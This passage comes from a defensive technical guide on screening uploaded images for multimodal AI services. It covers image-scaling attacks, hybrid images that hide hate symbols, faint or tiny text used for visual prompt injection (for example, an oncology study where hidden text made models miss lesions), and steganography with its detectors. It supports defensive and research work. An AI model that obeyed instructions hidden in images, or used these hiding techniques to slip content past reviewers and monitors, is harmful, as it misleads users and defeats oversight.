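### Larger model inputs

The published results come from small inputs, mainly 224 by 224, and none of these studies tested its detectors at the input sizes of current commercial VLMs. The formula for the peaks suggests that the frequency methods would often have little to detect at those sizes. The table applies the formula to the 4000 by 3000 photograph from the inventory example and to one very large upload.

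| Upload and recipient | Scaling ratio (width, height) | Predicted peaks, without the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, classifier with a 224 × 224 input | 17.9, 13.4 | 220 |
| Photograph, GPT-6 Astra at "low" | 7.8, 7.8 | 48 |
| Photograph, ShieldGemma 2 | 4.5, 3.3 | 14 |
| Photograph, GPT-5.4 at its default | 2.2, 2.2 | 8 |
| Photograph, Claude 4.7 and later | 1.8, 1.8 | 0 |
| 8000 × 8000 upload, Claude 4.7 and later | 4.1, 4.1 | 24 |

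Below a ratio of 2, the only position left is the centre, which the detectors ignore. Traces may still appear elsewhere in the spectrum, but someone would have to work out where and test the result. The 2023 study does not report results by ratio, so it is also unclear how reliable a detector with 8 or 14 positions would be.

Small ratios also make hidden pictures harder to produce. The risk is therefore greater in components that still shrink images heavily, such as thumbnailers and older classifiers, and the published detectors are best suited to those components. The last row shows how far a very large upload can raise the ratio even for a current model.

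Research on current models has focused on attacks. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) studied scaling attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash and left rigorous tests of defences to future work. *DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a frequency-based detector for VLMs, but it measures the overall balance between coarse and fine detail and how evenly the energy is spread. It does not use the positions predicted from the resize dimensions, so its results do not show how well the peak detectors work.

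Both families of detection methods probably miss some newer images. Zhao and colleagues generated images whose text becomes readable to a model at a smaller size, without relying on a grid of altered pixels. Median filtering barely changed the success rate of these images, which suggests that comparing an image with a filtered copy would miss them too. Comparing the text a model recovers at several sizes worked better.

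The image pairs from Cakiroglu and colleagues pose the opposite problem, because the two images differ at full size but are identical when shrunk. Area averaging does not prevent this at the whole-number ratios they examined. A detector that re-enlarges the small image might detect the missing detail, but it would also detect the small print lost from an ordinary document.

### Running a detector in a live service

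The detector should examine the decoded upload at its original size, before the service shrinks or recompresses it. JPEG compression makes small changes harder to detect. In the 2023 tests, peak spectrum's accuracy on changes to small areas was 85% at JPEG quality 90 and 71% at quality 50. Its accuracy on whole-image changes stayed at 96% or higher, and heavy compression also stopped many of those changes from working.

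Each component that shrinks the image needs its own check, because the expected peaks and the re-enlarged copy depend on that component's input size. False alarms add up across these checks, so six checks with a false positive rate of 1% each could flag as many as 6% of ordinary uploads. For a recipient such as Gemini, whose exact pixel dimensions Google does not list, the operator must estimate the size before running any of these checks.

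Even a single check with a 1% false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million images a day and 100 of them are altered. A detector that catches all 100 would also flag about 10,000 ordinary images, so only about one flag in a hundred would be right. Blocking flagged uploads would therefore be a mistake. If the service already resizes images safely, it can let flagged images through, log them, and look for accounts with repeated flags. A reviewer should still look at the pictures, since someone who sells patterned fabric may be flagged repeatedly for ordinary photos.

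Operators should set the threshold using images from their own service's traffic. ImageNet consists of photographs, so the published false positive rates may not hold for screenshots, scanned magazines or spreadsheets, which have many regular patterns and fine details. Kim and colleagues set their threshold at the value that only 1% of 1,000 ordinary images exceeded. An operator can do the same without any altered images, but needs them to measure how many attacks the detector misses. Quiring and Rieck published the dataset and code from their 2020 tests for further research on these attacks.

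## Checking pictures whose subject depends on viewing size

Some pictures show a different subject at small size, even though nobody has tampered with individual pixels, because their coarse shapes depict one thing and their fine detail another. A safe resizer doesn't prevent this because it keeps the coarse shapes, and the peak detectors miss it because there is no regular grid of changes to find.

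### Coarse shapes and fine detail

A hybrid image combines the coarse shapes of one picture with the fine detail of another, so which one a person sees depends on the viewing size. *Hybrid images* (Oliva, Torralba and Schyns, 2006) gives the example of a bicycle that becomes a motorcycle when the viewer steps back a few metres. Up close, the blurred motorcycle looks like shadows behind the bicycle.

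Researchers measure detail in cycles per image, the number of light-dark pairs that fit across the picture. Oliva and colleagues describe an experiment in which the coarse picture contained up to 8 cycles and the fine one started at 24. At two pixels per cycle, the coarse picture needs 16 pixels across and the fine one needs at least 48, so a copy 32 pixels wide keeps the coarse picture and loses the fine one.

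Ordinary thumbnails are larger than that. A thumbnail 320 pixels wide can hold 160 cycles, so it may still contain much of the fine picture. But a thumbnail a tenth as wide as the original looks as small as the original would from ten times as far away, so a person may see only the coarse picture because the fine detail is too small for the eye to make out. A person and a classifier can therefore disagree about the same thumbnail.

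The motorcycle is present in the full-size file as differences in brightness between large areas, so careful averaging preserves it. Aliasing, by contrast, produces false patterns that are not in the full-size file.

Looking harder at the full-size picture doesn't help much. In the same experiment, people who saw a hybrid image for 30 milliseconds named the coarse subject, and those who saw it for 150 milliseconds named the fine one. They were unaware that the picture had a second subject. Oliva and colleagues say that in a successful hybrid image, it is almost impossible to switch deliberately to the other subject until the viewing distance changes.

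They also found that hybrid images differ statistically from natural photographs. In a photograph, edges at one level of detail tend to line up with edges at the next, while in a hybrid image the levels split into two unrelated groups. This difference might help flag hybrid images, but they did not build or test a detector.

Image generators can now produce a related kind of picture, in which the light and dark parts of an ordinary scene form a word or a shape. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a well-known example, a crowded street where people's clothes spell "OBEY" from a distance. Many such pictures are harmless art, but people have also used the technique to spread hate symbols.

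### Thumbnails and the people who review them

A thumbnail usually differs from the full picture in more than size. Many products crop it to a fixed shape, sharpen it to offset the softness that shrinking causes, and compress it again.

Cropping a 4000 by 3000 photograph to a square removes a quarter of its area, which can cut off a banner at the edge or split a coarse shape beyond recognition. Sharpening raises the contrast of the remaining edges, which may make a coarse shape clearer or harder to separate from its surroundings, but it cannot restore lost detail. As JPEG compression increases, it blurs small print long before it removes a shape that fills the frame.

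A service should therefore screen the thumbnail file it publishes, not just a copy that the classifier's software has shrunk. Other websites and messaging apps may make their own previews from a shared link, with crops that the service doesn't control.

Reviewers who see only thumbnails will miss small things. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) gives the example of a car 20 pixels wide in a drone photo of 8000 by 6000 pixels. In a thumbnail 320 pixels wide, the car would be less than one pixel across.

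Reviewers who see only the full picture can make the opposite mistake and miss hidden content. Qu and colleagues asked three annotators from their team to look for hateful words and symbols in generated scenes. The annotators first saw each scene unaltered and, if they found nothing, then saw blurred and zoomed-out versions. They eventually found a complete message in 1,571 scenes, but had missed it in the unaltered version of 540 of them (34%). For slurs and other hateful words, the share was 59%. These annotators had a list of the possible messages and knew they were looking for hidden content, so an ordinary reviewer would probably miss more.

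A review tool can deal with both problems by showing the full picture, the published thumbnail and a much smaller or blurred copy side by side. This takes reviewers little time and works better than telling them to look carefully.

### What models miss at full size

The most recent broad test of commercial models is in *SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, March 2026), which hid digits, letters and Chinese characters in 1000 by 1000 pixel images and asked six VLMs and ten people to read them. The table gives the results for generated scenes. The last column shows accuracy when the researchers sent three blurred and shrunken copies along with the original.

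| Reader | Original only | Original and three smaller copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 56.6% |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 4.4% | 82.4% |
| People | 99.0% | – |

The models could read the characters when nothing hid them, with accuracy between 87.5% and 97.7% on a plain white background. When the characters were hidden, asking the models to imagine squinting or stepping back made almost no difference, and GPT-5.2's accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 4.2%.

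Tu and colleagues attribute the failure to fine background detail. They measured which parts of an image drew the most attention from CLIP, a widely used image encoder. In images of plain characters, nearly all the high-attention areas fell on the characters. In the hidden-character images, the share was about 60% and rose to 88% after blurring and shrinking.

The studies of hidden shapes described here all tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, so the exact scores may be out of date. The gap between people and models is still large enough to justify testing a current model before trusting it with this task.

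Older results show the same weakness in moderation services. In 2025, Qu and colleagues tested six classifiers and nine VLMs on their 1,571 hateful scenes. The best classifier, the open model Q16, caught 20.9% of the hidden words and 24.5% of the hidden symbols. The four commercial moderation services caught less than 2% of either, and no VLM caught more than 10.2%.

Hiding the message only partly explains those low scores, because some of the commercial services also missed most of the same words and symbols when they weren't hidden. GPT-4o's results show the effect of hiding more clearly, since it recognized every open message but only about 3% of the hidden ones.

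### What shrinking and blurring gain

Early results suggested that shrinking alone would solve the problem. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) introduced HC-Bench, a set of 112 generated scenes, half with hidden text and half with hidden objects. Eleven VLMs recognized 0–5.4% of the hidden content at full size and 91–100% after the images were shrunk. The paper recommends sizes of 32–128 pixels, but bases that range on tests of a single image.

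Gains were much smaller in later tests. *ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 84 HC-Bench images that contain objects or Latin text.

| Width of the copy | Objects recognized | Words recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 128 pixels | 17.9% | 46.4% |
| 85 pixels | 26.8% | 57.1% |
| 64 pixels | 28.6% | 50.0% |
| 40 pixels | 28.6% | 35.7% |
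| 32 pixels | 21.4% | 28.6% |

With only 56 objects and 28 words, the differences between neighbouring sizes amount to a few images. Shrinking clearly helps, but far less than the original study reported. Liu and colleagues used a different model and scoring method, and they left out a follow-up hint in the original protocol that gave away the answer. They could not tell which of these changes mattered most.

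Shrinking the images can make recognition worse if the model is small enough. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, tested the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL on all 112 images. It recognized 17.0% at full size but only 2.7% at 64 pixels, probably because the tiny copies contained too little information for it.

The best size also depends on the hidden content. Tu and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B to measure how much each of their three smaller copies contributed, for both generated scenes and noise patterns.

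| Copies sent with the original | Large characters | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 76.1% | 65.4% | 47.0% |
| 200 pixels | 54.3% | 90.5% | 74.7% |
| 400 pixels | 15.1% | 87.2% | 88.0% |
| All three | 77.2% | 92.1% | 92.0% |

A character that fills the frame has to be shrunk a lot to be recognizable, but that much shrinking would destroy a small one. The set of images given to the model also has to include the original. On SimpleVQA, a test of ordinary questions about pictures, the model's score fell from 47.5% to 5.0% without the original, but only to 46.5% with it.

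Blurring a picture at full size can work better than shrinking it. Liu and colleagues tested both methods on their benchmark of 6,000 images, which contain 50 shapes and 50 words hidden in different scenes at three levels of visibility. The model recognized 19% of the shapes and 54% of the words in copies shrunk to 40 pixels, compared with 35% and 60% in full-size blurred copies. They chose that blur setting after seeing the results, so its advantage may be somewhat smaller on new images.

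Qu and colleagues got their largest gain by blurring each image and then spreading out its brightness values to raise the contrast. This increased the share of hateful images caught from 3% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 21% to 82% for Q16. These figures don't measure how many harmless pictures the same treatment would flag.

### Faint shapes and purpose-built detectors

Neither shrinking nor blurring works well on the faintest shapes. At the lowest visibility in the benchmark from Liu and colleagues, the model recognized 1.1% of shapes at full size, about 6% in copies 16 or 32 pixels wide, and 15% with the best blur.

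The researchers' own method, ControlTrace, reached 45%. It uses a small neural network trained on pairs of generated scenes and the patterns hidden in them. For each new scene, the network produces a grey drawing of its estimate of the hidden pattern, and a VLM then identifies what the drawing shows. JPEG compression and moderate noise changed the method's accuracy on faint shapes by at most 2 percentage points.

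ControlTrace's accuracy depends heavily on the type of picture it was trained on. On images from one of four other generator set-ups designed for hidden content, it recognized 4.8% of shapes, while the multi-copy method from Tu and colleagues recognized 22.6%. An adaptive attacker with access to the network cut ControlTrace's accuracy on faint shapes from 43% to 9%. A service could use it as an additional check, but should not rely on it alone.

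Chen and Soydaner designed a detector for platforms that keep a library of known slurs and symbols. It makes seven versions of each upload, including a blurred one, one with higher contrast and one that shows only outlines, and compares them with the same seven versions of every library entry. A trained component sets the weight of each version for a given picture.

On messages it had not seen in training, the detector caught 95.9% of hateful scenes and wrongly flagged 9.4% of scenes with harmless hidden digits. Its balanced accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 79.5% for a version that used only the original view and 89.1% for one that weighted all seven views equally. It performed worse on unfamiliar families of symbols. The harmless test images all had something hidden in them, so the false positive rate on ordinary photographs could be quite different.

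### False alarms on ordinary photographs

Liu and colleagues tested ordinary photographs, and their results are a reason not to simply add a small copy to every check. They told the model it could answer "none", then counted how often it reported a hidden object in 10,000 photographs without one. The table also gives the share of faint shapes each method named correctly with the same question, and the average time per image in a separate speed test.

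| Method | Faint shapes named | Photographs wrongly reported | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 40-pixel copy | 0.7% | 10.5% | 84 ms |
| Original and three smaller copies | 3.9% | 9.0% | 374 ms |
| Seven versions, most common answer wins | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1,126 ms |
| ControlTrace | 36.3% | 5.3% | 146 ms |

With the 40-pixel copy, the model reported nonexistent objects in ordinary photographs far more often than it named the faint shapes that were present in other pictures. This comparison understates how well shrinking can work, because it does much better on clearer shapes and on words. A moderation service would also ignore most of these false reports, because the objects reported, such as cats, don't violate its policies. The service needs to count how often the model reports a prohibited subject that isn't there, which Liu and colleagues did not measure.

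The wording of the question also affects the results. The method with three smaller copies named 12.7% of the faint shapes when the question didn't offer "none" as an answer, and 3.9% when it did. An operator who tunes a prompt only on images with hidden content will be tempted to choose the wording that makes the model guess.

### Which sizes to screen

Published results support checking several sizes, but no study has established a standard set. For photographs, four views made from the normalized copy are a reasonable starting point.

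| View | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The largest size the classifier accepts | Ordinary content and small text |
| The published thumbnail, for example 320 pixels wide | What people see while scrolling, including the crop |
| A copy 128 pixels wide | Words and medium-sized shapes |
| A copy 64 pixels wide | Shapes that fill most of the frame |

The software should make the two smallest copies with a method that uses every source pixel. A scanned page or a collage may need separate small copies of each section, because a shape in one corner gets very few pixels when the whole page shrinks to 64 pixels. If the classifier handles tiny images badly, a blurred full-size copy can replace the smallest copy.

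Checking small versions of a picture is also useful before an agent receives it. The images from Zhao and colleagues contained text that a VLM could read only after the images were shrunk, so a scan for prompt injection should cover every size at which the agent may receive the picture.

How much processing the smaller copies add depends on how the model handles images. A current Claude model uses 4,740 tokens for a 4000 by 3000 photograph. By Anthropic's formula, copies 320, 128 and 64 pixels wide need 108, 20 and 6 tokens, which together add less than 3%, not counting any repeated instructions. ShieldGemma 2 enlarges every input to 896 by 896 pixels, so four views take four times as much computing as one. Tu and colleagues placed their smaller copies on full-size white backgrounds, which raised the input from 1,023 to 2,949 tokens per image and the time from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds.

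### Combining the verdicts

A majority vote is a poor way to combine the views because a hidden subject may be recognizable in only one. When Liu and colleagues asked the model about seven versions of each picture, at least one answer was correct for 45% of the hidden shapes, but the most common answer was correct for only 19%. A service that screens for these pictures should look more closely at any picture flagged in at least one view.

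That rule raises the number of false alarms. Suppose each of four views wrongly flags 1% of harmless images, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one view raises a false alarm is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁴ ≈ 3.9%

Of a million harmless uploads, about 39,000 would need a closer look instead of 10,000. To keep the total false positive rate at 1%, the operator would have to set each view's threshold to a rate of about 0.25%, and each view would then miss more harmful images.

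The four views come from the same picture, so their false alarms are not independent. A window frame that resembles a prohibited symbol may cause a false alarm at every size. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless images in each view, the share flagged at least once can range from 1%, if the same images are flagged in every view, to 4%, if each view's false alarms fall on different images. To find the real figure, the operator has to run the classifier on all four views of harmless images from the service and count the images flagged at least once.

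Correlated misses also limit the benefit, since a shape too faint to recognize at 128 pixels is often too faint at 64. One unreliable view can raise the false-positive rate of the whole set. If the smallest copy alone wrongly flags 10% of harmless images, the combined rate is at least 10%, however good the other views are.

The operator can set a separate threshold for each view and drop any view that adds false alarms without catching anything new. If the classifier flags only a small view, a stronger model or a person should check the picture before the service blocks anything. A human reviewer should see the flagged view beside the full picture and describe what it shows before reading the classifier's label, because a hint can make people see a shape that isn't there.

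If the reviewer confirms a prohibited subject, the service should remove the picture at every size. Replacing only the thumbnail would leave the subject visible to anyone who zooms out or steps back from the screen.

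## Finding faint text and data hidden in pixel values

A person can look at a picture at every size and still miss content that affects a model. This may be faint text, which is ordinary writing in very small letters or in a colour close to its background. A model reads faint text directly, as it reads a headline. Steganography instead spreads a message across the values of many pixels, and a model can't recover the message without the matching decoder.

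Faint text and data hidden in pixel values call for different checks, though people often confuse them. Enlarging a picture and raising its contrast makes faint text readable to anyone, but a message encoded in pixel values still looks like noise. A word drawn in a grey one level darker than the page is faint text, however hard it is to see.

*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) shows that some images steer a model's tone or point of view without readable text or a decoder. These images are closer to adversarial examples, and the checks below are not designed to find them.

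### Measuring contrast

W3C, the web's standards body, measures the contrast between text and background with this ratio:

contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one. According to W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition*, relative luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white:

L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

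R, G and B are amounts of light, so the stored values need converting first. Dividing each stored value by 255 gives c. If c is at most 0.04045, the amount of light is c / 12.92. Otherwise it is ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4.

Grey text with a value of 250 in all three colours has a contrast ratio of about 1.04 on a white page, where every value is 255. For the grey, c is 250 / 255, or 0.980, and L is 0.956, so the ratio is 1.05 / 1.006.

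| Text and background | Contrast ratio |
|---|---|
| Black on white | 21 |
| Grey 118 on white | 4.5 |
| Grey 23 on near-black 6 | 1.13 |
| Pure yellow on white | 1.07 |
| Grey 250 on white | 1.04 |

The accessibility minimum for ordinary text is a contrast ratio of 4.5. The minimum is meant to keep text comfortable to read, including for people with somewhat weak eyesight, so text below that ratio is not necessarily hidden. Most people can read a caption at a ratio of 3.

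The ratio is also a poor guide to what a model can read. Yellow text on white has almost no contrast by this measure, but the blue values of the text and the page differ by the full 255, which is a large difference in a model's input. The formula also does not account for letter size, and it compares only two flat colours. For text on a photograph, an operator has to compare the letters with the pixels next to them.

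*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small open models could detect noise patterns at different contrasts. The models were mostly less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, though some were more sensitive to fine ones, and the results changed with the wording of the question. A model's advantage with faint text therefore probably comes in large part from receiving exact pixel values, unaffected by glare or a dim screen, and from processing parts of the page that a person would skip.

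### How small text can get

The best recent measurements of how well models read small text come from an "eye exam" in *Know When to Zoom*. The researchers printed random five-character codes in black on a white label, at ten sizes, and placed the label on grey images of four sizes. The table gives the height of a capital letter, in pixels of the original image, at which a model read half the codes without error.

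| Model and setting | Image 1024 wide | Image 4096 wide | Image 8000 wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, default | 4.7 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, default | 4.2 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "high" | 4.2 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "auto" | 4.3 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 4.2 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 5.4 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

On the smallest image, every model could read letters 6 pixels high or less. On larger images, the letters had to be larger, mainly because the services shrank the images.

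Web pages shrink images as well, often by more. If a page shows a 4,096-pixel-wide photo in a column 1,024 pixels wide, letters 6.5 pixels high in the file are about 1.6 pixels high on an ordinary screen, too small to read without zooming in. Claude Sonnet 5.5 would still read about half of such codes from the file. This can happen without anyone hiding text, for example with the small print on a photographed poster.

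The exam also provides an estimate of the pixel size of Gemini's input, which the inventory lists as "unknown". Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved as if the service shrank large images to a long side of about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels at "high", which matches the default, and 3,100 to 3,400 at "ultra high". The researchers inferred these figures from reading accuracy and warn that they may be too large.

Crisp printed codes are easier for models to read than text on filmed objects. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) compared clean computer-generated eye charts with household objects that volunteers filmed while walking backwards. Most current models kept at least 90% character accuracy on the charts down to about 5 pixels, though the limit was higher for some older models, such as 7.2 pixels for GPT-4o. On the filmed objects, accuracy began to fall at around 20 pixels. An operator can use the 5-pixel figure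 for screenshots and rendered PDF pages, but it is far too low for photographs of signs and packaging.

A model may also read small text without acting on it. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested injected instructions on four models and found that they had little effect at 6 pixels. The effect rose rapidly as the text reached 10 to 12 pixels and did not increase further at larger sizes.

### What models read at low contrast

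In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) asked four older open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to read single words in lighter and lighter grey. Accuracy changed sharply over a narrow range of contrast, and that range depended on the model and the font size. A single cut-off for "too faint to read" would therefore be wrong for some models.

Text can affect an answer even when it is only partly readable. Ide and colleagues rendered 100 questions with their source passages, printed a wrong answer in black and gradually faded everything else. As the other text faded, the share of answers from IDEFICS2-8B that contained the wrong word rose from 24% to 36%. For Qwen2-VL-7B, it stayed between 4% and 6%. A contract with promises in bold type and exceptions in pale grey could similarly mislead IDEFICS2-8B.

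The most detailed study of faint instructions, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025), used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, endoscopy pictures, skin photographs and tissue slides. The researchers added text telling the model to describe the organ as healthy, and counted how often the model failed to report the lesion.

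| Model | Lesions missed without the instruction | Lesions missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These figures combine instructions in the chat with instructions in the images, at several sizes and contrasts. The low-contrast text was grey (pixel value 23) on near-black (6), which has a contrast ratio of 1.13 in the earlier table. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint text and tiny text did about as much harm as large, clear text. Faint text affected the Claude models less. With it, Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of lesions instead of 69%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33% instead of 58%. There were too few patients for the exact percentages to be reliable, but the difference between the models is large.

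The researchers say the faint and tiny text is not obvious to human observers, but they measured the models' answers and did not test what clinicians noticed. Their composite images were 4457 by 2846 pixels. Anthropic's current rule for older Claude models would shrink an image of that size by a factor of more than 3, so resizing may explain part of the difference between models.

Clusmann and colleagues also tested three defences: a reminder to follow the highest ethical standards, a second copy of the model that looked for malicious content and reviewed the answer, and both together. None worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reminder cut the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. The same text can mislead a second model that receives the same image, so that model is a weak check unless it gets the recovered words in a form it can judge separately.

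Later work on surgical video is consistent with the Claude results. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) added false text to ten clips that showed bleeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 77% of the time with a prominent overlay and 87% with small red text. Qwen 2.5-VL was right 42% and 88% of the time, and GPT-o4-mini-high 50% and 73%. The small text misled the models less, but all three still did worse than with no added text.

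*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested newer models and found that very small injected text rarely worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and that text at the lowest contrast tested never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less sensitive to text size. Models seem to read faint text more reliably than they act on it, since most models in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) still detected text that people could hardly see. According to *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026), the security company DeepKeep reported in July 2026 that near-invisible text in images, a technique it calls InkJect, made several OpenAI and Anthropic models take unauthorized actions. Davison gives no success rates.

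The results suggest that fading or shrinking an instruction usually makes it less effective. They don't support treating faint text as harmless, because the exceptions include widely used models, and a provider can change how faint or small a text its model can read with any release.

### Checking for faint text

Contrast stretching takes a narrow band of brightness and spreads it over the full range:

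v′ = 255 · (v − a) / (b − a)

Here v is the old pixel value, v′ is the new one, and a and b are the ends of the band. Values outside the band become 0 or 255. With a band from 245 to 255, the grey 250 text becomes 128 while the page stays white, and the contrast ratio rises from 1.04 to about 4.

Stretching the whole range of an ordinary page does nothing, because the page already contains both black and white. The software has to stretch narrow bands of values or small areas instead. A reasonable set of copies includes one for the lightest values, one for the darkest, one for each colour channel and one with the contrast stretched separately in each small tile. The colour channels help reveal text such as yellow on white. Stretching also magnifies compression noise. In the example, an error of 2 levels becomes one of about 50, so a heavily compressed photo turns into coarse grain.

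The next step is to run text recognition on the plain picture and each stretched copy, recording where each word appears and which version it was found in. Words found only in stretched copies are the faint ones. Enlarging the copies first helps with tiny letters.

However, conventional text recognition is a poor substitute for a VLM. On the sharp first frames of the videos from Tang and Shin, Google's text recognition service scored 0.82 on a 0-to-1 scale that penalizes both missed and invented words, close to the 0.89 of the researchers' 4-billion-parameter model. Across all frames, sharp and blurred, the researchers' model scored 0.73, while the engines EasyOCR and Tesseract scored 0.30 and 0.16. A service that scans pictures with Tesseract would miss much of the text a VLM can read.

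For that reason, the guarded model should also transcribe the picture, in a separate request with no access to tools. The operator should treat the transcript as untrusted text, since an instruction in the picture may influence it. The model may also invent text, but this seems to be a smaller problem. In the eye exam from *Know When to Zoom*, models almost never claimed to have read a code that was far too small for them. They may invent text more often in documents, because ordinary sentences are easier to guess than random codes.

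The last step is to compare the recovered words with what a person can read. Software can make a first estimate from the contrast ratio and the height of the letters as the page displays them, but the operator then needs people to calibrate it. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) describes a test that operators could adapt. Ten participants typed the text they could read in 300 images, each shown at 512 by 512 and 64 by 64 pixels, with two people assigned to each image. They had no time limit and knew they were looking for text. For a moderation service, a more realistic test would show the picture on its actual page for a few seconds and ask about the text afterwards.

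That study also found the opposite case, in which people read text that VLMs missed. Its images contained two layers of text, and people read both correctly in 96% of the larger versions, while VLMs read only one. A comparison should therefore record words that only people can read as well as words that only the model can.

Faintness alone is a bad reason to block an upload, because copyright lines, stock-photo watermarks, form hints and print showing through thin paper are all faint and nearly always harmless. It makes more sense to run the recovered words through the same policy and prompt-injection checks as any other text, which will pass a faint copyright line but not a faint instruction to email a file. If the checks are inconclusive, a reviewer can compare the contrast-stretched copy with the original.

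There is little evidence for this procedure. Ide and colleagues recommend normalizing the appearance of text and cross-checking a model's answers against text recognition, but they tested neither. An operator should measure how often the procedure misses harmless words at known sizes and contrasts, and how often it raises false alarms on ordinary uploads. Agents that work from screenshots also encounter faint text, and they may have less time for checks.

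### How data hides in the lowest bits

The textbook method of steganography uses the least significant bit of each colour value. A value from 0 to 255 takes eight bits, and the last bit adds only 0 or 1 to the total. For example, 154 is 10011010 in binary and 155 is 10011011, so the software stores a 1 by using 155 or a 0 by using 154. A program that has the order of the positions can reassemble the message from the last bits.

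A photograph of 4000 by 3000 pixels has 36 million colour values, so its lowest bits can hold 4.5 megabytes, enough for several novels. The change is invisible. On average, half the bits already have the right value, so half the colour values stay the same and the other half change by 1. The mean squared error is:

MSE = ½ · 0² + ½ · 1² = 0.5

The PSNR, the measure of similarity used for image-scaling attacks, is then:

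PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / 0.5) ≈ 51 dB

Quiring and colleagues counted 25 dB as a strong match in their tests of altered images. At 51 dB, the mean squared error is about 400 times smaller. Neither a careful reviewer nor a similarity threshold can be expected to catch a change that small, even with the original for comparison.

Newer methods use trained neural networks to hide data, including whole pictures inside other pictures. They change more than the lowest bits but adapt the changes to the image. In *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best method tested hid a complete second picture while keeping a PSNR of 44 dB.

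### Detecting hidden data

Steganalysis, the detection of steganography, looks for statistical traces. Filling the lowest bits with a random-looking message evens out the counts of neighbouring values. Suppose a photo has 900 values of 154 and 700 of 155. If every value carries a message bit, about 800 of each will remain. The chi-square test adds up the differences over all such pairs:

χ² = Σ (nₖ − mₖ)² / mₖ

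For each pair k, nₖ is the count of the even value and mₖ is the average of the pair's two counts. The pair in the example contributes 12.5 before embedding and close to 0 afterwards. A total much lower than an ordinary photo's suggests hidden data.

Two related tests compare neighbouring pixels. RS analysis measures how flipping the lowest bits changes the smoothness of small groups of pixels, and sample pair analysis (SPA) counts particular combinations of neighbouring values. The best recent results for these tests and for learned detectors differ widely.

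| Detection method | Hidden data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square test | Plain lowest-bit hiding | 100% detected |
| RS analysis | Plain lowest-bit hiding | 80% to 92% detected |
| SPA | Plain lowest-bit hiding | 35% to 42% detected |
| Hand-designed features and a standard classifier | Five ways of hiding a picture in a picture | 80% to nearly 100% accurate |
| StegNet and SiaStegNet, neural networks | Seven ways of hiding a picture | Average F1 of about 0.98 or higher |
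| StegNet and SiaStegNet | Five ways of hiding text | Average F1 of about 0.97 |
| SRNet and SiaStegNet, neural networks | A new method based on image styles | 51% to 52% accurate |

The first three rows come from *Adaptive Fuzzy Logic-Based Steganographic Encryption Framework* (2026). The chi-square result needs caution because the test detected 100% of altered images even at 0.05 message bits per pixel. If 5% of the values carry scattered message bits, the counts in the example only move from 900 and 700 to about 895 and 705, a change that is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A test that flags every image would also detect 100% of altered ones, so a detection rate means little without a false positive rate.

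The fourth row is from *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026), where a detector using hand-designed features was 99.9% accurate at identifying images made with the hiding method DeepMIH. Sun and colleagues tested the same family of features with a different classifier and different images, and got an F1 score of 0.59 on DeepMIH, lower than the 0.67 they would have got by flagging every image in their balanced test. The set-up evidently matters as much as the type of detector.

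Neural networks did much better in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Against DeepMIH, SiaStegNet scored 0.999 on one image collection and 0.993 on the other. The strongest detectors trained in half an hour or less and took about 1.5 milliseconds per image, while DeepMIH took 153 hours to train. Defenders therefore have a large advantage in computing time, but that alone doesn't decide whether they succeed.

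But those detectors had trained on examples from the method they were looking for. Sun and colleagues found that performance fell sharply on unfamiliar hiding methods, image collections and types of message. *Style as Cover* (2026), the source of the last row, reports near-chance detection of its own new method. In that comparison, detectors identified most of the older methods with over 60% accuracy, far below the scores in *Stego Battlefield*. Their accuracy on the older methods rose with more training examples.

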